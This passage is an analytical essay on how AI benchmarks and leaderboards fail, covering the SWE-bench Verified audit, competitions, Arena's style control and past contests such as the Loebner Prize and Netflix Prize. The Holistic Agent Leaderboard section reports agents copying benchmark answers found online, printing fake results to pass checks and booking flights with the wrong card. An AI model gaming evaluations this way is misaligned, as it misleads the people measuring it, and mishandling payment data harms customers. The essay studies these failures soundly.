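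OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The tests often required a detail that the task description never mentioned. In one case, the tests called a function by a particular name, so a correct repair that used any other name failed.

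The 59.4% error rate covers only the 138 tasks that were hardest for the model. It comes to about 82 faulty tasks, or at least 16% of the 500 in the whole test. The *SWE-bench Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of AI models, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95 tasks, so faulty checks could account for most of the remaining failures.

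OpenAI also found contamination when it had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its identification number. Some of the recent gains may therefore have come from memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting the scores and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, in which it found fewer and milder signs of contamination.

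Arena has no answer key, so it avoids wrong keys and faulty checks, but its own errors are harder to find. If an auditor shows that an answer in GSM8K's key is wrong, the organisers can correct it and recalculate every score. When an Arena voter prefers a fluent but mistaken answer, the vote looks like any other. The errors found in fixed tests are a good reason not to treat those tests as the standard for judging votes, but they don't show that votes are more accurate.

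### Why a shared test can help even if its scores are wrong

Another defence concerns what shared tests have done for research. In *50 Years of Data Science*, a history of the field that began as a 2015 talk, the statistician David Donoho credits the computational linguist Mark Liberman with describing what Donoho calls the common task framework. Competitors enrol and use the same public set of correctly labelled examples, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog", to build a rule that predicts the label. A referee then runs each rule on examples the competitors have never seen and reports the score automatically.

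In *50 Years of Data Science*, Donoho calls this arrangement, together with a research culture that values accurate prediction, the "secret sauce" of machine learning. Part of its appeal is that an unknown student and a famous laboratory are scored the same way and have no committee to persuade. When a new method wins, other researchers can adopt it and build on it. This is a historical argument, and no one can rerun the past few decades without shared tests to see what difference they made. But a test can guide research in this way even if its scores are inaccurate in absolute terms, as long as it ranks better methods above worse ones.

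The computer scientist Moritz Hardt (2025) sets out the critics' case in full in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, including Goodhart's law and the danger that researchers will gradually fit their models to the quirks of one test. He replies, in an article of the same title from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that accuracy figures rarely carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but the order of the models often does. He therefore regards rankings, rather than scores, as the main scientific product of benchmarks.

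The best evidence concerns ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers competed throughout the 2010s. When a group built a new ImageNet test set by the original procedure, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, equivalent to about five years of progress, but the models stayed in almost exactly the same order. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset of the same size but otherwise as different from ImageNet as they could make it, and trained the main model designs of the ImageNet years on it. The designs ranked in the same order as before, and each improved on earlier designs by a similar amount.

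In these experiments, the models' ranks were more reliable than their scores, though critics often say that people should look at the scores and ignore the ranks. A harder set of photographs lowers every model's score, but if all the scores fall by roughly the same amount, the order stays the same.

Today's language models don't meet the conditions of those experiments. In the common task framework, all competitors learn from the same examples, whereas each AI company trains on its own data, some of which may resemble a particular test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, acknowledge that language-model benchmarks give contradictory rankings, even when the benchmarks are meant to test similar skills. One explanation is that some models are better prepared for a given test than others. A student who has practised on past papers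 may beat a more able student who has never seen the format, and then lose to the same student in another subject.

Zhang and colleagues test this by giving every model the same extra training for a benchmark before scoring it on that benchmark. The rankings then agree much better. Public leaderboards don't do this, and outsiders often can't, because many companies don't let anyone else train their best models. It would also rank models by their potential, which a researcher may want to know, whereas a customer wants to know how well each one works as sold. Hardt's finding therefore strongly supports the older tradition of shared tests, but supports a current leaderboard of chatbots only conditionally.

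### Competitions with deadlines

In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues argue that fixed public tests are no longer adequate for modern AI. They propose relying instead on competitions, in which independent teams attempt the same task during a fixed period and an objective rule ranks the results. They worked at Kaggle, a Google-owned company that hosts such competitions, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They also have more than a decade of experience with how competitors cheat and how organisers accidentally reveal answers.

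Sculley and colleagues worry most about leakage, which is any way a model can use information it should not have. In one Kaggle competition to find artificial signals in radio-telescope data, the organisers had processed the files in order of their correct labels, so competitors could read the answers from the files' timestamps. Sculley and colleagues suggest treating a test as leaked from the moment anyone posts it online or sends it to a model over the internet. By that rule, most tests of commercial chatbots leak the first time they are used, because the questions have to be sent to the company's computers.

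Kaggle can avoid this by keeping the test data hidden and running the competitors' programs on its own computers, with no network connection. Giving every team a new task at the same time adds further protection, because no team can learn from another's published result and the task is equally new to all.

With a deadline, organisers can go further and use test data that does not exist when teams submit their work. In a 2023 competition called CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted what certain proteins do in the body. Laboratories published the answers only in the months after entries closed, so no person or model could have looked them up. The Konwinski Prize does the same for software repair. Its organisers freeze the submitted models for three months, collect new faults from open-source projects during that time, and then test the models on them. Testing on new faults prevents the kind of contamination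 that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

A permanent leaderboard can keep its questions hidden, as several do, but models don't all enter at the same time or by a deadline, because the leaderboard is meant to accept new models as they appear. This gives later entrants an advantage. For instance, OpenAI could study how GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 before its next model took the test. Arena is more like a competition in that both models in a battle receive the same new prompt at the same time. But Arena never closes entries, and its prompts go to the developers' computers.

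Sculley and colleagues call Arena a strong step towards solving these problems, but they caution that an anonymous crowd can't supply carefully designed tasks or judge work that needs specialist knowledge or days of checking.

Once a competition's answers are public, nobody can repeat the test with next year's model under the same conditions. Sculley and colleagues accept this and would rather have a trustworthy result that applies to one date than a repeatable result that may be contaminated. A more serious limitation is that the strictest format requires teams to hand over their models. Companies with secret models are unlikely to do so, and those are the models most leaderboard readers want to compare. The method therefore works best for open-weight models and for systems built for one task.

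### A leaderboard built for research

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run from Princeton University, is a permanent ranking designed for researchers. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. They ran 21,730 attempts at a cost of about $40,000. They used the same software for every test and published a complete log of what each agent did.

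The leaderboard plots accuracy against cost, which makes some rankings look quite different. On a test of scientific data analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 30% and its smaller o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the price. A list ordered by accuracy would put GPT-5 first without showing the price. The most expensive entry was among those with the best accuracy for their cost on only one of the nine benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues also found that setting a model to reason for longer did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

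The logs were at least as informative as the scores. The researchers used a language model to search them for suspicious behaviour and checked a sample of its findings by hand. In eight cases on one web-research benchmark, agents had found the benchmark's answers online and copied them. Other agents wrote programs that just printed a plausible result to pass the checks. In a customer-service test, some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. An agent that declines to answer and an agent that leaks a customer's card number both score zero on such a test, although a business would regard them differently.

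The search also exposed a mistake in the evaluation. For an airline customer-service benchmark, the researchers had used a ready-made agent from the benchmark's official files, and its instructions contained test questions. They had already paid for the runs when they noticed, and they discarded the results. Without the logs, the inflated scores would probably have gone onto the leaderboard.

These results cover models from 2025, so they are little help in judging which model is best now. The leaderboard also inherits any faults in the tests it uses, which include a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified. Cost limits its coverage too, and the team left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web-browsing benchmark because running it would have cost about $20,000. The leaderboard's lasting contribution is to let readers investigate a score, which they can't do with a vote count or a company's chart.

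### How some researchers use rankings

For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists, most of them doctoral students, about how much weight they give leaderboard rankings. The interviewees distrusted leaderboards but used them anyway. They treated a ranking as a "weak prior", a first guess that later evidence can easily overturn. One described using rankings to shorten the list of models to try. Seven of the eight relied mainly on colleagues' recommendations to choose a model, and seven relied heavily on trying models themselves.

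All eight participants preferred crowd-voted arenas to fixed tests. Some found votes easier to interpret, and one said that a score of 68% or 72% on MMLU meant nothing to them. Seven knew that companies can tune models to a fixed test, and five said votes might be manipulated. Seven wanted leaderboards to show what each model costs.

The eight participants were recruited through one Canadian university and the researchers' contacts, so they can't represent computer scientists in general, and Sadeghi and colleagues don't claim that they do. Five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study. The interviewer showed them examples of both kinds, so their preference for arenas was partly a first impression. The paper is also inconsistent about its main finding, the mixture of distrust and use, which it reports for all eight participants in the text but for six in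 a chart. The interviews do show that people can use a ranking without believing it, and that a leaderboard can save a researcher time without being accurate enough to settle the choice.

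## Earlier public contests and their rules on publicity

Critics of today's leaderboards suspect that a large audience makes measurements less reliable, while defenders think a leaderboard can draw a large audience and still measure well. Organisers have tested software in public for decades, some seeking as much publicity as they could get and others banning advertising. Five of these contests show where publicity did damage and which rules limited that damage.

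### The Loebner Prize

The first Loebner Prize contest took place on 8 November 1991 at the Computer Museum in Boston. Ten members of the public sat at terminals and tried to tell whether they were conversing with a person or a program. The businessman Hugh Loebner had founded the prize to put the Turing test into practice. Under this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine counts as intelligent if a questioner can't distinguish its typed conversation from a person's.

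The organising committee, led by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, knew that no program of the time could pass the full test, so it made the task easier. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, describes the rules from the viewpoint of a referee at the event. Each entrant chose a single topic, and the judges had to keep to it and could not use "trickery or guile". The committee recruited judges with no special knowledge of computing through a newspaper job advertisement. Each judge ranked the contestants from least to most human, then drew a line between those they took to be programs and those they took to be people. The program with the best average rank won $1,500.

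Publicity affected the measurement. Equipment failures delayed the start by almost two hours and left only two people to compare with the six programs. Because reporters had deadlines, the committee cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven.

Joseph Weintraub's program won, and five of the ten judges mistook it for a person. Its topic was "whimsical conversation". It often repeated the judge's words with the pronouns swapped, a trick from a 1965 program called ELIZA. When a reply made no sense, the judge could attribute it to whimsy. Shieber thought this was an elegant use of a loophole and that the win was deserved. By Shieber's count, three judges mistook a woman who was an expert on Shakespeare for a computer, at least one of them because she knew too much.

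Turing had predicted that by 2000 the average questioner would identify the machine no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. On that figure alone, Weintraub's program had succeeded nine years early. Weintraub advertised it as the "first to pass the Turing Test" until Dennett threatened to sue. But Turing's questioner could ask about anything. There were also only ten judges, and even if they were a random sample of the public, five in ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 19% and 81%.

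Shieber's main objection was that the contest rewarded the wrong kind of work. He argued that a prize is useful when its purpose is clear and its goal lies just beyond current technology. The Kremer prize for human-powered flight, set up in 1959 and won in 1977, met both conditions. Shieber asks the reader to imagine a similar prize in 1492, with a contest every year for the highest flight. The first winner has big springs on his shoes, and because the next contest is only a year away, everyone else builds bigger springs. After twenty-five years the organisers announce that flight has made little progress, although Leonardo da Vinci has meanwhile been studying anatomy and the flight of birds. Robert Epstein, the director of the real contest, had concluded from the 1991 event that AI had made "little progress" in twenty-five years. Weintraub won again in 1992 with the same strategy.

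Loebner's reply, *Why a Loebner Prize*, gives developing the Turing test itself as the prize's main purpose, since people had discussed the test for decades and nobody had tried it. He also reversed the argument about springs, saying that a yearly prize would let contestants work on long-term ideas and enter when they were ready. He added that research on springs might have been useful too, since Mozart complained in 1781 that a ride in the mail coach had hurt his backside. The point about long-term work is reasonable, but a yearly prize also rewards whoever has the best trick that year, and the 1992 result was what Shieber's argument would predict.

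Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, objected to the Loebner Prize's publicity more than to its test. In a 1995 post that Salon's *Artificial stupidity* (2003) reproduces, he called the prize an "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign" and offered $100 to anyone who got Loebner to revoke it. Loebner answered that he would stop only when a program won the grand prize. This meant Minsky had promised $100 to that program's creator, so Loebner began listing him as a co-sponsor.

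Dennett had proposed a qualifying round to improve the science while keeping the show. Its tasks would be dull but informative, such as working out what a pronoun refers to, and he compared them to the "school figures" that skaters once had to perform. Only programs that did well would go on to the public final. Loebner refused, and Dennett resigned, according to Dennett's account in Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* (2003). Salon's reporter sided with Loebner and suspected that the academics disliked seeing their field's failures on display. This view has some merit, because the contest showed the public how poor the programs were, though it taught them nothing about the research that Shieber thought important.

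### How close the parallel with Arena is

The Loebner Prize is the closest early parallel to a crowd vote on chatbots, though the details differ a good deal. In both, ordinary people judge conversations without knowing who or what produced them, and their overall impressions decide the result.

| | Loebner Prize, 1991 | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Ten people from a newspaper advertisement | Anyone who visits the site |
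| Topic | Chosen by the entrant | Chosen by the visitor |
| Judge's task | Decide which partners are human | Pick the better answer |
| Contestants per judge | All eight | Two at a time |
| Length of conversation | About seven minutes | 1.3 turns on average, in data to January 2024 |
| Known right answer | Yes | No |

Arena has millions of votes, so it avoids the small-sample problem, and Weintraub's trick would not work there because developers don't choose the topic. Deception was also part of the Loebner contest, since a program won by hiding that it was a program, whereas an Arena model can win honestly by giving a more useful answer.

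The 1991 contest was easier to check than Arena in one respect, because its organisers knew which terminals had people behind them and could count the judges' mistakes. Arena can't count its voters' mistakes this way, so Shieber's complaint about tricks applies to it only if voters often reward an impression of quality over actual quality. The results of that contest can't settle whether they do.

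The Loebner Prize moved further towards entertainment over time. The organisers dropped the limits on topic in 1995. The last contest, in 2019, had no panel of judges. AISB (2019), the AI society that ran it, held it as part of a public-outreach event with an art exhibition and chatbot workshops for schoolchildren. The program Mitsuku won for the fourth year in a row.

### TREC's ban on advertising

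The US standards institute NIST takes the opposite approach and restricts publicity about its yearly Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a version of the common task method in which companies and universities search the same documents with the same queries. Every participant, and any other organisation that wants access to the archive of results, must sign an agreement. It states: "No advertisements using the TREC evaluation results can be placed" in newspapers, magazines or other publications. It also forbids press releases to national or international media.

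Participants may mention results in brochures and on websites, but their claims must be accurate, name the measure and refer readers to the full proceedings. They may not compare themselves with a named rival on an individual test, and other comparisons between systems need a test of statistical significance. NIST can exclude anyone who breaks the agreement from future conferences.

TREC's advertising ban left participants free to enter systems that might fail. As TREC (2012) explains in a statement on advertising, a company may submit a research prototype instead of its product, or deliberately weaken one part of a system to study another, so a low score can result from a sensible experiment. If a rival could use that score in an advertisement, the company would have good reason to enter its safest system or not take part, and other researchers would learn less.

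Scores also depend on effort. In TREC's 2011 exercise on searching legal documents, six teams spent ten hours or less on document review in individual rounds, while a seventh spent 150 hours in one round and 500 in another. Ranking the teams by score would partly have reflected their resources. The organisers barred one participant from future conferences for advertising such rankings, according to the report quoted in ArnoldIT's *The TREC 2011 Results and Predictive Whatevers* (2012).

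That case shows that the rule was enforced but did not stop everyone. Exclusion does little to deter a company that has already got the result it wanted. The ban also makes TREC less useful to the public. A law firm can't use TREC to choose search software, and NIST says that TREC is not a product test. Only participants and selected government staff can attend the conference, so outsiders have less chance to ask awkward questions.

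### Audited results in advertisements

Database companies ran tests because they wanted something to advertise, so a ban on publicity would not have worked for them. In the mid-1980s they competed over how many transactions, such as cash withdrawals, their systems could process per second. They used a loosely defined test called TP1, which made their systems look faster than they were because it left out the network and the time users take to respond. In 1985 the computer scientist Jim Gray and 24 colleagues anonymously published a stricter test, DebitCredit. Companies adopted the name but often dropped the requirements that slowed their systems down.

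*Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998), a history written for the Transaction Processing Performance Council itself, describes the council's early years. The industry analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to form the council in August 1988. Its first benchmark, TPC-A, appeared the next year. Each company had to publish a full report of its test and give the cost of the whole system along with its speed. Rivals read these reports closely and complained about them, so the council set up a procedure for hearing challenges and withdrawing results that broke the rules.

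Companies still advertised accurate results in misleading ways, a practice the industry called "benchmarketing". In June 1991 the council adopted rules that required companies to quote its results with accuracy, care and "candor", which it defined partly as "needful completeness". The council could order a retraction or fine a company for a serious breach. A rule like this would cover claims such as OpenAI's announcement of a 99.9% score for GPT-6 Astra, which did not mention the special set-up.

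The larger reform came after a scandal. In April 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding a feature to its database solely to raise its TPC-A score. Oracle replied that it had followed the rules as written, and Shanley concedes that Oracle had a point. The council never ruled on the accusation, but it banned any feature whose main purpose was to improve a benchmark result without helping real customers, and it required a certified auditor to approve every result before a company could publish it. The ban took effect in June 1994, and Oracle withdrew all its TPC-A and TPC-B results by October.

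In effect, the ban targets one form of Goodhart's law. Applying it requires a judgement about purpose that no automatic scoring program could make. Auditors could make that judgement because they saw the whole system before the advertisement appeared. The council's members also had an advantage over outside critics because they were competitors who understood each other's methods and had money at stake.

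The best TPC-A result rose more than 100-fold, from 33 transactions per second in 1990 to 3,692, but Shanley accepts that real systems did not improve that much. The first entries were poorly tuned, and companies later learned from each other how to get higher scores. IT Jungle (2004) reported that some of the worst gaming on TPC-C, a later benchmark, involved the prices companies quoted for the equipment. In September 2009 the council reprimanded Oracle for breaking its fair use rules, according to TPC's *Press Releases*. The rules reduced abuses and made it possible to punish them, but did not end them.

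Running a test cost companies hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions, which kept small firms and universities out. Some database companies controlled publicity more cheaply with the "DeWitt clause", a licence term that forbids customers to publish benchmark results without the seller's approval. A 2026 talk at FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, dates the clause to 1982. Unlike TREC's ban, which restricts what tested companies can say about themselves, the clause lets a tested company decide what others may say about it.

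### Baidu's extra attempts on ImageNet

A public ranking can also put pressure on the people who enter it. In 2015 researchers at Microsoft, Google and the Chinese company Baidu were competing for the lowest error rate on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Microsoft reported 4.94% in early February, and Google reported 4.8% five days later. On 11 May Baidu announced 4.58%, a lead over Google of about 220 images on a test set of 100,000.

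Three days later the organisers noticed irregularities on the server that scored entries. ImageNet (2015) reported that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between 28 November and 13 May, including more than 40 times in five days in March. The limit was two submissions a week, or about 48 over the period. The organisers said that extra attempts allowed a team to pick the best of many similar systems by test score, and to use the scores to decide what to develop next, which was the purpose of the training and validation images. They declared Baidu's results not directly comparable with other teams' and asked the company not to enter for twelve months.

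Baidu dismissed the team's leader, Ren Wu, after an internal inquiry found that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit. Wu denied cheating. In AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015), he quoted the rule on the submission page, "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week", and argued that "you" meant each person. The paper had five authors, so by his reading the team could submit ten times a week, or about 260 times in all. The wording was loose, but a limit per person would have given large teams more attempts than small ones. Wu also admitted that the team had twice submitted more than ten times in a week.

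Nobody showed how much the extra attempts contributed to the 4.58% result. Baidu's system may well have been excellent, but readers could no longer tell. The limit on attempts worked only if the organisers knew who was making them, and anyone could evade it by opening more accounts. The organisers took more than five months to notice, then had to take the server offline while they dealt with the problem.

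### The Netflix Prize

Netflix had already run a public leaderboard that depended less on contestants' honesty. In October 2006, it offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in its predictions of customers' star ratings for films. It released about 100 million past ratings for teams to learn from and asked them to predict about 2.8 million more.

Netflix secretly divided those 2.8 million ratings into two halves. The public leaderboard showed each team's error on one half, the quiz set, while the error on the other half, the test set, decided the prize. Caltech's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* explains that teams did not know which ratings belonged to which half and could submit only once a day. A team that tuned its system to the public scores would therefore gain nothing unless the improvement also held on the test set.

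More than 50,000 people took part in the Netflix Prize. The contest ended in July 2009 with a race between two alliances of teams. One of them, The Ensemble, finished ahead on the public leaderboard but did not win. The error rates in the table come from *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012). Lower rates are better, and Cinematch was Netflix's own system.

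| System | Public half | Hidden half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinematch | 0.9514 | 0.9525 | 0.0011 |
| BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos | 0.8554 | 0.8567 | 0.0013 |
| The Ensemble | 0.8553 | 0.8567 | 0.0014 |

The rules counted only four decimal places, so the hidden scores were tied, and BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won because it had submitted about twenty minutes earlier. The last column shows that the hidden half was slightly harder even for Cinematch, which Netflix had not tuned to the leaderboard. After almost three years of public competition, the finalists' scores worsened by only 0.0002 or 0.0003 more than Cinematch's. They had improved on Cinematch by about 0.096, so at most a tiny part of their gain came from fitting the public half.

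Netflix put two methods from its contest into use, though people often cite its decision not to use the full winning system as proof that the contest was a stunt. According to Amatriain's *Big & Personal* (2013), a paper from inside Netflix, the company took the two methods from the entry that won a $50,000 progress prize in 2007, adapted them to handle more than 5 billion ratings, and was still using them six years later. Together they reduced the error to 0.88, an improvement of about 7.5% on Cinematch, Netflix's existing system. The final winning system blended hundreds of models to reach 10%, and Netflix judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work.

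By then Netflix was also moving to streaming, and its interest had shifted from predicting stars to choosing what to show each customer. Amatriain describes the error in predicted ratings as a "proxy question", which Netflix had picked because it was easy to measure. The hidden half guaranteed that the winners predicted ratings well, but it could not ensure that predicting ratings stayed relevant to the business. Netflix still benefited from the contest, and its chief executive, Reed Hastings, said it had got much more than its money's worth, according to Fortune's *Box office boffo for brainiacs* (2009). Other researchers benefited too, because the rules, as reproduced by Jsoftware (2006), required winners to describe their methods publicly.

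Two researchers showed that someone might be able to identify customers from the supposedly anonymous ratings Netflix had published for its first contest. Netflix cancelled a planned second contest because it feared legal trouble.

### What each rule costs

Audience size does not explain which of these contests measured well. Netflix's contest had a live leaderboard and a million-dollar prize, and its scores proved reliable. The Loebner committee shortened its test to meet reporters' deadlines, and Loebner insisted on a winner every year, which gave reporters a story whether or not the programs had improved.

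Of these rules, hiding half of the results did the most good for the least money, but it works best in a contest with a closing date. A permanent leaderboard must either publish its hidden scores, which lets developers tune to them, or keep them secret, which prevents readers from seeing the ranking that counts. As a partial substitute, Arena requires new votes before it confirms the score of a model tested under a code name.

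Audits can catch tricks that a hidden test would miss, such as adding a feature that no customer would use. But they would be hard to carry out when companies release new models nearly every week, and someone would have to pay for them. TREC's ban costs little to run, but an organiser that adopts it loses most of its audience. A government institute can accept that loss, but a company that relies on a famous ranking to sell evaluation services probably can't.

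## Whether votes measure quality or appeal

A vote on Arena records which of two answers a visitor preferred, but not why. The visitor may have noticed a mistake in one answer, or liked the look of the other. The Loebner contest could not show how often people reward an impression of quality over quality itself. Arena, however, has released enough votes and answers for researchers to look for patterns in which answers win.

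### What can win a vote besides content

A long answer looks thorough, and headings, bold type and bullet points make it look organised. To test how much such impressions matter, Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare answers with deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or contained bad grammar. Because the experiment dates from 2023 and used deliberate errors, it can't show how often voters miss the accidental errors of today's models.

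Answers with a friendly tone also tend to win more votes. In 2025 Arena had a Google model label the tone of answers on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Under the rating formula, that share corresponds to a gap of about 100 points, nearly four times the distance between first and tenth place in November 2026. Some of the gap may arise because the models that write most cheerfully are also better in other ways.

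Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to some visitors asking the model to insult them for fun and preferring a model that does it properly. If so, they are right to reward the tone, because they asked for it. Length and formatting can also make an answer better. A beginner may need a longer explanation than an expert, and a numbered list is often the clearest way to give instructions. Appeal is a problem for measurement only when it wins votes for an answer that is no better.

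Agreement with the user is harder to study. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) explains that a warm reply may be "adapting communication style to aid understanding" or distorting the truth to please. The paper also cites evidence that flattering answers make people surer that they behaved well and less willing to repair a quarrel. Someone who votes right after reading such an answer would record their satisfaction before any harm became visible.

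The closest evidence from Arena itself concerns political disputes. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models, collected between April and July 2025. They found 81 votes in which one answer took a side, the other presented several views, and the voter picked a winner. The answer that took a side won 54% of the time, well within the range expected by chance. The voters' opinions are unknown, so these votes can't show whether people favoured answers they agreed with.

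### How Arena subtracts style

In 2024 some followers of the ranking wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, placed so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) attributed part of this to style and introduced a correction called style control. Arena's site now carries the article as *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang.

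The correction extends the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that A beats B depends only on their strengths, s_A and s_B. Style control adds a term for the difference in style between the two answers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A − γz))

Here z is how much longer A's answer is than B's in a particular battle, divided by their combined length, and γ is how strongly voters favour length. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (words or parts of words) give a z of 20/1,020, or about 0.02. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 20/60, or about 0.33, because 20 extra tokens matter much more in a short answer. Headings, bold type and lists each get their own z and γ.

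Arena estimates γ and the strengths together from the votes. It can separate γ from the strengths because each model's answers vary in length from one battle to the next. If models tend to win more often when their answers are unusually long, the fit attributes that part of their success to length. Arena then publishes the strengths without γz, so the corrected ratings estimate how often A would beat B if their answers had the same length and formatting.

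In an invented example, B's answers are three times as long as A's, and B wins 55% of their battles, an advantage of ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Here z is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. If the γ fitted to all the votes is 0.8, length adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to B's advantage. Subtracting that leaves B at a disadvantage of 0.2, so B would win only 45% of battles between equally long answers. On Arena's scale, B moves from 35 points ahead of A to 35 points behind.

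When Arena corrected its rankings for style, GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose. On a set of harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. Of the four style features in the correction, length had by far the largest effect. When Arena added emoji and tone to the correction in 2025, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Arena now applies style control to its main text ranking by default.

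Li and colleagues warn that their analysis is observational. A model that works through a reasoning problem step by step writes a longer answer and is also more likely to be right, so subtracting the effect of length also removes some real quality. Li and colleagues therefore propose randomised trials of length and formatting. If voters saw the same content in plain and decorated versions, any difference in their votes would come from the decoration.

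The correction can also fall short because it adjusts only for features that someone has measured. It has no variable for agreement with the user or for false confidence.

### Mistakes that voters do not notice

In an example from Surge AI, a visitor asked about cake pans, and the winning answer confidently stated that a 9-inch round pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. At equal depth, the rectangular pan holds about 84% more. If the two answers were alike in length, layout and tone, every style difference z was zero, so the correction did not change the vote. The vote would count in full towards the rating of the model that was wrong.

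Jung and colleagues estimated how often this happens in mathematics. They selected 2,773 prompts with a definite answer, had two language models mark the replies, and kept the 2,143 battles on which the models agreed. In 23% of these, only one reply was right, and voters chose it 74% of the time. Most of the mistakes involved complicated formulas or exact calculations, such as discounts, taxes and square roots. The 74% is approximate because both models could be wrong about the same reply, but it is close to the agreement between crowd and experts that Arena's founders reported in 2024.

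In another 67% of the battles, both replies were correct. Voters still picked a winner in 56% of these, presumably because of how it explained the answer. Jung and colleagues labelled half of the winning replies concise and nearly half elaborate, which doesn't fit a simple rule that longer answers win.

These proportions matter because votes about style can outnumber votes about correctness. Suppose model A answers 90% of questions correctly and model B 80%, independently of each other, and B has the more pleasant style. In 1,000 battles, both are right 720 times. Voters pick a winner in 56% of those, or 403, and if B's style wins 60% of them, B gets 242 votes and A gets 161. Only A is right in 180 battles, and only B in 80. If voters choose the correct answer in 74% of these, A gets 154 votes and B gets 106. B therefore wins by 348 votes to 315, although it makes twice as many mistakes.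 Style control would put A ahead only if B's advantage came from something the control measures, such as length or formatting.

Surge is much more critical. It reviewed 500 Arena votes by hand and disagreed with 52% of them. It says voters skim for two seconds and then click on whatever looks impressive, and it considers the whole system broken. But in the article, Surge doesn't explain how it chose the 500 votes, who reviewed them, or how often reviewers agreed with each other, and it gives no timing data to support the two-second claim.

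The 52% is also hard to reconcile with other evidence. If every vote were a choice between two answers, people voting at random would disagree with Surge about half the time, so 52% disagreement would mean that Arena's voters had no skill. The option to call a tie makes disagreement more likely, and answers from recent models may be so close that careful judges disagree too. Even so, voters who picked the right answer to three-quarters of the mathematics questions were not choosing at random.

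Surge has a commercial interest in the matter because it sells evaluation by people it recruits and competes with Arena for AI companies' business. It also publishes its own rankings, including one for *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work. This commercial interest is a reason to want more detail about the 500 votes. Readers don't need the same caution with the cake pan example, because they can check the arithmetic themselves.

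Arena generally answers such criticism with style control. It argues that people care about both an answer's style and its content, and that statistics can separate the two. Surge AI replies that no correction can turn careless votes into rigorous evaluation. That claim is too broad, since a large sample does reduce the effect of random carelessness. Surge is also wrong that there is "no quality control", at least since Arena began filtering out abnormal voting in September 2025. But that filter does not remove the vote of someone who sincerely believes a false answer, and style control does not correct that vote.

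### How the order changes with the prompt

An overall ranking also depends on what visitors ask. Jung and colleagues sorted the prompts into 53 subjects and ranked the models in each. They compared each subject's ranking with the overall ranking using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Subject of the prompt | Correlation with the overall order |
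|---|---|
| Applied engineering, home maintenance, servers and storage | above 0.93 |
| Simple queries and quick facts | 0.76 |
| Web front-end development | 0.70 |
| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 |

None of the eight Claude models in the data ranked in the overall top 20, but three ranked in the top five for data processing. Jung and colleagues used a language model to explain these wins, and the explanation it produced was precision with structured data. MiniMax-M1, from a Chinese company, ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses. It also ranked fourth for correct answers, so its popularity in mathematics had some basis in skill.

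Some subjects would differ from the overall order by chance, because each has far fewer votes, but a record of 138 to 30 is much too lopsided to be chance. The overall ranking averages over the questions people bring to the site, about 30% of which concern programming and software. A different mix of visitors could therefore change the order even if every model and every voter's judgement stayed the same.

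Jung and colleagues built an interface that lets people choose and weight the subjects they care about. A company making a tutoring app, for instance, could drop the programming prompts and count history and science more heavily. This makes the ranking more relevant to that company but less precise, because it uses fewer votes. Reweighting also doesn't correct voters' mistakes.

### Fable 5.2 and Muse Wonder in November 2026

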